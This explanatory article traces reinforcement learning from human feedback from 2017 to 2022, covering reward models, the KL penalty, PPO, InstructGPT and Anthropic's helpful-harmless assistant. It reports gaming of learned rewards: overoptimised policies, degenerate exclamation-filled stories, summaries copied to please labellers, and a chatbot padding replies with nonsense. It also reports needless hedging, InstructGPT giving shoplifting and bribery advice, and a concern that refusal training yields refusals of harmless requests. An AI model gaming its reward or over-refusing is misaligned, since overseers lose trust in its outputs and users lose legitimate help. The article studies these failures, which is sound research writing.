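# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for dialogue systems around 2022

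## How comparisons between answers train a dialogue model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from human judgements. Its best-known use is in chatbots. People read two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. Several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained dialogue systems on human judgements in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a July 2023 conference tutorial (Lambert and Ustalov, 2023), listed ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama-2-chat as products that relied on the method.

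The usual procedure has three steps: supervised fine-tuning, fitting a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

### Why next-word prediction falls short

A language model is first trained to predict text. It gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adjust the model in pre-training to make the documents in a very large corpus as probable as possible.

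The objective of predicting text makes no reference to a user. On the web, the question "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" may be followed by a good answer, but also by a second question, a joke or an advertisement. A model that has captured the corpus well will give some probability to each. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because training captures the statistics of language while the user wants a particular goal met. For many goals, such as the paper's example of a user who wants a funny reply, nobody can write down a formula to train on instead.

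In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select example answers, and developers continue training the model on them with the same next-token objective, so that it learns to imitate them. The fine-tuned model usually answers a question, where the original model might have continued it. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three defects of imitation when the task is writing summaries. The objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. And in use, the model continues from its own earlier words, which can lead it into text unlike anything in the examples.

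Training on written examples also requires people who can write good ones. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the observation that people can often recognise good behaviour they could not demonstrate themselves, and comparisons make use of that ability.

### From comparisons to a score

For the second step, labellers see a prompt and two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers take a copy of the supervised model and replace its last layer, the one that outputs token probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number. This is the reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model). Its score for an answer is r, and the link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by two statisticians on ranking things from paired comparisons:

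P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula assumes that a labeller perceives each answer's true worth plus some random error, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, Zeng and colleagues derive exactly this probability.

Training then minimises the average of −ln P(the labeller's choice). If two answers' scores differ by 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller prefers that answer and 1.31 if the labeller prefers the other. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points also corresponds to a probability of winning. A score gap of 1 equals about 174 points (400/ln 10) on the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

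| Score gap | Predicted preference | Elo points | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 100 people compared the same two answers and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest when A's score was almost exactly 1 higher than the other answer's. The gap between the scores therefore measures how lopsided the vote is, not how much better A is in any other sense. A small improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than a large improvement that half the labellers miss.

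The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies, and developers have to choose it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. For the same reason, comparing answers to one prompt doesn't directly show whether any of them is better than an answer to a different prompt.

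The model also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. The formula doesn't allow for slips either, which happen even when the right choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues accounted for them by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

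Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried marks out of ten in an early version of their work. They gave them up, although marks seem to carry more information than a choice between two answers, because two good labellers would use the scale differently and marks drifted during training as people adjusted to the changing quality of what they saw.

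Lambert and Ustalov put a reward model's typical agreement with human labels at 65–75%. People do not agree with each other much more often. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

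### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In the third step the supervised model becomes the policy, the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Here an action is a token. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt x, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers do not use the raw score, however. They use

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

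where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the deduction. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

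Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, so an answer that has become 100 times more probable than it was at the start loses 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23 points of reward. This penalty is mild for any one answer, and a policy can still change a lot if its new answers score enough higher on the reward model.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model is needed mainly because the reward model has only seen certain kinds of answers, and its scores for very different ones are unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories cheerfully without the penalty. Its published samples contained exclamation marks and disconnected word fragments, which the reward function scored highly. The penalty also helps keep some variety in the answers, since a policy that always gives the same reply has moved far from its starting point. However, it does not remove the underlying problem.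 Stiennon and colleagues found that with enough optimisation the score kept rising while the summaries got worse, an effect known as overoptimisation.

The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the starting model's probability reweighted by score. An answer that the starting model could never give stays impossible. With β = 1, a score advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by 2.7. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by e²⁰, nearly 500 million, so the policy in effect always gives the top-scoring answer. Actual training stops well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap on a test task where they knew the true reward. After two million sampled continuations, their policies were still clearly below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

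In 2022, most developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the finished answers. Another network, the value function, estimates the final reward from each unfinished answer. Comparing the actual outcome with these estimates shows which tokens turned out better or worse than expected. PPO makes the better tokens more probable and the worse ones less so, but its objective offers no further gain for pushing a probability outside a narrow band around its value at the start of the round. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

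This band limits how much the policy can change in any one round, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it can move from the supervised model over all the rounds together.

PPO takes a lot of compute. Besides the policy, it requires the reward model, the value function and a frozen copy of the starting model, which in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments were all the same size as the policy. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter policy this way took about 320 GPU-days.

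### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, also known as rejection sampling or reranking, the supervised model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The supervised model needs no further training, but it has to generate n times as much text for each reply.

Choosing the best of n still shifts the distribution of answers, and the shift has a simple formula:

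KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and a single draw can be derived by ranking all the answers that the model might give to a prompt by score. An answer's position in that ranking, u, runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over those best draws. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This assumes that no two answers tie; ties make the true divergence smaller.

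For n = 16 the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Each further doubling of n adds roughly 0.7. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Ziegler and colleagues let their cheerful-story policy move 10 nats from its start, and best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 draws per answer to match that. The formula puts both methods on one scale, so their gains in quality can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

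### What dialogue adds

Summarising turns one post into one summary, but a conversation has several turns, and a good reply depends on what both sides have already said. The common solution is to treat the whole conversation up to the user's latest message as the prompt, and the next reply as the answer. In the labelling interface that Lambert and Ustalov show, a person chats with the model, receives two candidate replies and marks the better one.

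The reward arrives only when the reply is complete, so a reply of 200 tokens gets one number. That number doesn't show whether the opening was good and the last sentence spoiled it. Training relies on the value function and on averaging many samples to work out which tokens deserve the credit.

Scoring one reply at a time also ignores how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question may lead to a much better answer two turns later, but its reward reflects only what a labeller thought of it when it appeared. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) instead added the user's response to the conversation and estimated future reward from there, so a reply could get credit for what the user did next.

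Another difficulty is that the prompts change as the model is trained. A summariser gets the same posts however it writes, but in a chat, every prompt after the first contains the model's own earlier replies. When training changes those replies, users respond differently, and the policy ends up in conversations that neither it nor the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had expected dialogue to be awkward for supervised models for much the same reason, and argued that the goal of dialogue is hard even to define without the human participant. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons from conversations with the newer model and training again.

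### From games to summaries, 2017 to 2020

Researchers used the method on games and simulated robots before applying it to language. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which showed the better behaviour. With 700 such comparisons, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder: 5,500 human comparisons produced substantial learning on most of the seven games, but the agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

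*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported a test that is directly relevant to later chatbots. When all the comparisons were collected before training began, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added human demonstrations, so that the agent first imitated an expert and then improved through comparisons. Developers later trained language models in the same order.

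Jaques and colleagues used human reactions to train open-ended chat models with reinforcement learning, but without comparisons, a learned reward model or PPO. They designed the rewards by hand from signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer messages and typed laughter, and also rewarded the model for asking questions. The data were 14,232 pairs of user message and reply, collected from more than 40 chatbots. They trained on these pairs with a form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action.

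Without a KL term, the trained model asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to its maximum length, often with nonsense. Adding the term kept the model fluent, and it became polite and cheerful. Crowdworkers scored the KL versions at about 14 to 15 points out of 35, compared with 11 to 12 for the others. This is strong evidence that the KL term helps but weak evidence that the rewards do, because the KL versions got no better quality ratings than the model they started from. Users' explicit votes were too rare to train on well.

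Ziegler and colleagues combined the learned reward model, the KL penalty and PPO to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four because labellers chose the best of four texts. The method needed little data to change the model's style. After training on 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

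When trained to summarize using 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, in 71% of cases for posts from the discussion site Reddit and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The model had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. Labellers and researchers chose the same summary well under half the time, while two researchers agreed in about 60% of cases.

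A coding error in the same project showed how little the KL penalty controls content. One change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but was optimized for the lowest human ratings. It trained while the researchers were asleep and came to produce only sexually explicit text, because the instructions told labellers to rate such text very low.

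Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and supervised the labelling much more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave labellers regular feedback and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test subset, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). A policy with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size beat them in 43%.

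Some of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries were still preferred to the human ones about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model picked the better version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the effort put into collecting data, because the researchers had no budget to collect an equal amount of high-quality written examples and train on those.

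"Learning to summarize from human feedback" used a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, all between summaries. The paper listed dialogue first among the other tasks to which the method might apply, and in early 2022 OpenAI used the procedure to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions.

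## InstructGPT and its ranked outputs, early 2022

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on human feedback. The models have 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that they were now the default on its API, the commercial interface that lets other developers' software use its models. In March, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the data and training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

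OpenAI didn't build InstructGPT mainly as a chatbot. Contractors classed 8.4% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset as chat and 45.6% as requests to generate text, such as stories or advertisements. Because conversations were another kind of prompt, the same method could be used for dialogue, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT later in 2022.

OpenAI noted that the models on its API used the same human feedback as those in the paper but a "slightly different" training method. A comment under the forum post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* gives details from a later OpenAI description. OpenAI trained the API model text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, and it used PPO for the successor, text-davinci-003. The published results therefore don't directly measure the models customers were using in early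 2022.

### Where the prompts came from

Users of the original GPT-3 rarely wrote instructions because the model didn't reliably follow them, so OpenAI started by asking contractors to write prompts. Some prompts were for any task the contractor could think of, and others were based on uses that people had described when applying for API access. Contractors also wrote few-shot prompts, which contain an instruction and several worked examples.

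OpenAI trained a first model on answers to these prompts and put it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try the models. Prompts that customers typed there became the main source of data. OpenAI notified them that it might use their text for training. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, took at most about 200 prompts from each user, and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

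| Stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | Total | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers supplied most of the prompts overall, but contractors wrote 89% of those for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model was therefore trained on rather little of what customers asked for, which matters when comparing its results with those of the later stages. The contractors' prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made several training examples from one few-shot instruction by choosing different worked examples each time. The answers to these prompts were short, with half at 18 tokens or fewer.

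At least 96% of the data was in English.

### The contractors and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The contractors wrote the example answers, ranked the models' outputs and did most of the final evaluation.

Candidate labelers first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though they did not apply this cutoff strictly. They also graded the written replies and wanted an average of about 6 out of 7. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, because OpenAI could not legally hire on demographic criteria.

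Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Nearly 90% agreed that the pay was fair, but the conference version of Ouyang and colleagues' paper did not report what OpenAI paid.

Labellers producing the training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but in the final evaluations they usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The guide's advice for borderline cases was to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

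Ouyang and colleagues said that they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but they had labellers put helpfulness first when ranking outputs for training. Putting truthfulness and harmlessness first would have required decisions about when a model should refuse a request, and the right answer depends on the application. For example, someone who asks for toxic text might be building a filter to detect it. As a result, the reward model learned from rankings that favoured helpfulness, although labellers prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness when they evaluated the policy.

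### From rankings to a reward model

For each prompt, a labeller rated every answer from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as invented facts or violent content. The labeller then sorted the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 answers give 36. The interface allowed ties, which the researchers dropped from training.

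Ranking saves labour because a person can read nine answers once instead of reading 36 separate pairs. But the comparisons overlap, since if A ranks above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. A strict ranking of nine answers holds about 18 bits (log₂ 9!), about half of what 36 independent choices could hold.

This overlap caused the reward model to overfit when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate example. An answer in a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so it could influence eight updates during a single pass through the data. The model became better at the comparisons it had seen but worse at predicting new ones.

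Their solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The loss for a prompt is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where N is the number of pairs, y₁ is the higher-ranked answer in each pair, y₂ is the lower-ranked one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the prompt's pairs. The model scores each answer once, and a single update takes all the comparisons into account. It also costs less, because nine answers need nine passes through the model, while 36 separate pairs would need at least 36. Dividing by N gives every prompt equal weight, so a set of nine answers doesn't count six times as much as a set of four.

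Accuracy on unseen comparisons improved considerably. The researchers still stopped after one pass through the dataset, since further passes led to overfitting again.

InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three policy sizes. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, which was a particular problem because the reward model also provided the starting weights for PPO's value function. Running two additional networks of that size would also have taken much more compute. In early experiments, the 6B reward models led to equally good policies. Sharing one reward model also meant that differences between the policies could not come from differences in the reward.

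### PPO-ptx and the alignment tax

The reinforcement learning followed the procedure from the summarisation work, with a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.02, compared with 0.05). The policy generated 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each prompt.

PPO made the models worse at several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability on other tasks caused by training on human feedback. They worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use models without such training. To reduce it, they mixed updates on GPT-3's original training text into PPO, and called the result PPO-ptx. The policy then maximises

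average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average covers the policy's own answers, as before. The second covers passages z from the original training text and rises when the model gives them a higher probability. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for each answer, which doubled the training time. In their results, "InstructGPT" means a PPO-ptx model unless they said otherwise.

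The table gives the scores of the 175B models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and DROP often requires arithmetic or counting. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
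| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On DROP without worked examples, it recovered very little and still scored just over half of what GPT-3 did. The supervised model had lost about as much, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. Part of the loss may come from the format of the answers, because the score depends on matching a short reference answer, and most of the gap disappears when the prompt includes examples of such answers. Still, OpenAI overstated the result when it announced that it did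 not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests.

Ouyang and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of raising the penalty on KL divergence from the original GPT-3, using the 1.3B model. Even with the penalty coefficient β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the model didn't fully recover on DROP and SQuADv2, and its reward dropped sharply.

The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the two models only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how the model handles a passage about population statistics or a French sentence. It also deducts reward for any change in those answers, including the improvements that training is meant to produce. The pretraining term applies to a broad range of other text, which leaves the policy freer to change how it answers customers.

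A small KL penalty still helped. Labellers gave the best ratings to models trained with a penalty coefficient β of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2.

### How the labellers rated the results

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175B supervised model, which served as a common baseline. In the paper's headline result, the 1.3B InstructGPT model had a higher win rate than the 175B GPT-3, although it has less than a hundredth as many parameters. The win rates measure which responses to instructions labellers preferred, so they don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. OpenAI described the training as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt.

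For the 175B InstructGPT model, the researchers also reported these comparisons with other models of the same size:

| Opponent | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| Supervised model | 73% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

The few-shot prompt matters for judging the gain because plain GPT-3 often continues an instruction with more instructions, which makes it fairly easy to beat. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix to the customer's prompt that would make GPT-3 treat the prompt as a request, and they chose the one with the highest reward model score. This lowered the preference for InstructGPT from 85% to 71%, so part of the original gap came from how people prompted GPT-3. More than an hour's work on the prefix might have lowered the preference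 further.

Customers had written the test prompts for early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the supervised model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 examples. One explanation is that public tasks tend to be easy to score automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison shows that training data should resemble the intended use, but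 it doesn't show much about reinforcement learning, because the supervised model did better without it.

Labellers also marked invented facts in tasks where the answer should have used only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article. They found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. These figures combine all three model sizes because there were too few of these tasks to compare each size separately.

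The two additional training stages used about 1.8% as much compute as training GPT-3, not counting experiments or the contractors' work. The supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. The researchers concluded that for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building a larger model.

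### What OpenAI's own labellers could establish

Most of the people who rated these answers had also produced the training data. A model that had learned their personal tastes would score well with them even if other readers saw no improvement. To check for this, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers who had not produced any training data or taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

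The researchers tested the reward model in a similar way. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6% for the labellers left out, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose other choices were in the training data. Labellers in the training group agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about the same as the model's accuracy in predicting their choices. The unscreened labellers in the second group agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time, though a high agreement rate does not prove that the choices are correct.

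These checks make it unlikely that the gains came from the quirks of a few individuals. They are less useful against biases that the two groups shared. Both groups came through the same two companies, and if contractors in general tend to reward a cautious tone or a thorough-looking answer, the second group would have made the same mistake as the first. Labellers also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer had wanted, without seeing where the answer would be used. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so the data seldom showed where opinions differed.

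Even with those limits, an 85% preference is strong evidence that InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 with the same prompt. It is much weaker evidence about customers' satisfaction, which the study didn't measure, or about what people in general prefer. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the models to a particular group's preferences. They pointed out that the researchers had also shaped those preferences by writing the instructions and answering questions, and that OpenAI employees had supplied the first names on the API's waiting list.

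The 73% win rate over the supervised model cannot be credited entirely to reinforcement learning, because the training prompts also differed. The supervised model learned mostly from contractors' prompts, while the reward model was trained mostly on customers' prompts and PPO only on them, and these were closer to the test prompts. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained on another 30,000 contractor-written answers to customers' prompts instead of on rankings. The 2020 summarisation study did not report a comparison of this kind either.

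### Truthfulness, by computer and by hand

The public benchmark TruthfulQA provides a partial check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's customer data. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans. A model can avoid falsehoods by giving noncommittal answers, so the benchmark also measures whether answers are informative.

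OpenAI first scored the answers with language models trained to act as judges. By this measure, with the standard question-and-answer prompt, the 175B GPT-3 was both truthful and informative 25% of the time, and the 175B InstructGPT model 69% of the time. When people rated the answers instead, Ouyang and colleagues called the improvement small but significant. At the smallest model size, the automatic score rose from 19% for GPT-3 to 29% for InstructGPT, but human raters found InstructGPT slightly worse.

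The researchers thanked Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores had overstated the gains. In the introduction to their March paper, they nevertheless wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the conference version, Ouyang and colleagues changed this to "more often". The models that produced the automatic scores were trained on answers from earlier models, and InstructGPT's answers differed in style. This may be why the scores were inaccurate, though the researchers did not give a cause.

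In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) warned that a flaw in the benchmark's multiple-choice versions could inflate models' scores, and published a replacement. The flaw does not affect InstructGPT's results, which came from written answers.

### Hedging, false premises and harmful requests

Some of InstructGPT's faults seem to come directly from the feedback. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model replied that nobody could predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's density before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The reward model would then have learned to score cautious wording highly without learning when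 caution is called for.

The model also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers thought the training data contained too few such questions. They expected to greatly reduce both problems by having people search for these failures and then training on the results. The model also struggled with requests that combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

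InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although such prompts were rare in its training data. The evidence is only a handful of chosen examples, including a Swedish request for a story about a time-travelling frog, which produced a story mostly in English.

InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on social bias. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between them, with 1 meaning no preference. On pairs about gender and occupation, the 175B GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On a wider set of stereotypes, an instruction to be respectful made InstructGPT's choices more lopsided than GPT-3's (0.243 compared with 0.362). However, the measure registers any strong preference, whether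 or not it follows the stereotype.

InstructGPT followed instructions to be respectful or offensive more closely than GPT-3 did. Without either instruction, an automatic classifier gave the 175B versions of both models almost the same average toxicity score (0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3). When told to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 (0.196 compared with 0.233). When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was considerably more toxic (0.400 compared with 0.285).

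The researchers considered this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. When they asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 replied with a list of unrelated questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car. InstructGPT gave practical advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3's answer was harmless only because the model had misinterpreted the task. Training had removed that accidental protection without replacing it, since labellers had been told to value helpfulness most. Ouyang and colleagues planned to teach later versions to refuse some requests, but they warned that such a model might also learn to refuse harmless ones.

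## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, December 2021 to August 2022

While OpenAI was training GPT-3 to follow its customers' instructions, another AI developer, Anthropic, was working on a general chat assistant. Its paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) proposed that such an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

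Anthropic defined a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task concisely, asks for any details it needs, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also be truthful about its own abilities, not just imitate the tone of a humble expert. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely declines to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

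Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user wants help harming someone else. OpenAI had dealt with such conflicts in InstructGPT's training data by telling labellers to put helpfulness first. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained on both.

### A prompt as the starting point

Askell and colleagues first measured how much they could achieve without human feedback. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. When they put this text in front of a user's message, an ordinary language model continued in the same manner. Although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, the prompt made large models better at picking the harmless answer in a test of about 200 comparisons that the researchers had written.

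A long prompt takes up space in the model's limited context window and costs compute with every reply. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. If C is the prompt, X is a passage of ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training, the loss is

loss = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

The original model predicts each token of the passage with the prompt placed before the passage. The new model is given the passage without the prompt and is trained to produce the same probabilities.

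Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context predicts 64 next, and so does a distilled model. A model fine-tuned on the list has only learned that such lists are common, so it doesn't predict 64 until it has seen some of the sequence.

Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation reduced quality only slightly. Anthropic then used a distilled model as the starting policy for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had started from a model fine-tuned on thousands of human-written answers, whereas Anthropic's approach needed only the 14 conversations.

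### Pretraining the reward model on public votes

The same study tested when learning from comparisons works better than imitation. The researchers trained one model to score the better text in each pair higher, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and another to imitate the better text. The scoring model did much better on data with many degrees of quality, such as summaries, but there was little difference on pass-or-fail data, such as whether code passes its tests.

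A model trained to imitate examples must either use only the best ones, which leaves little data, or learn from mediocre ones too. A model trained to score them can learn from examples of every quality. Answers in a conversation usually differ in quality by degrees, so the result favoured reward models for dialogue.

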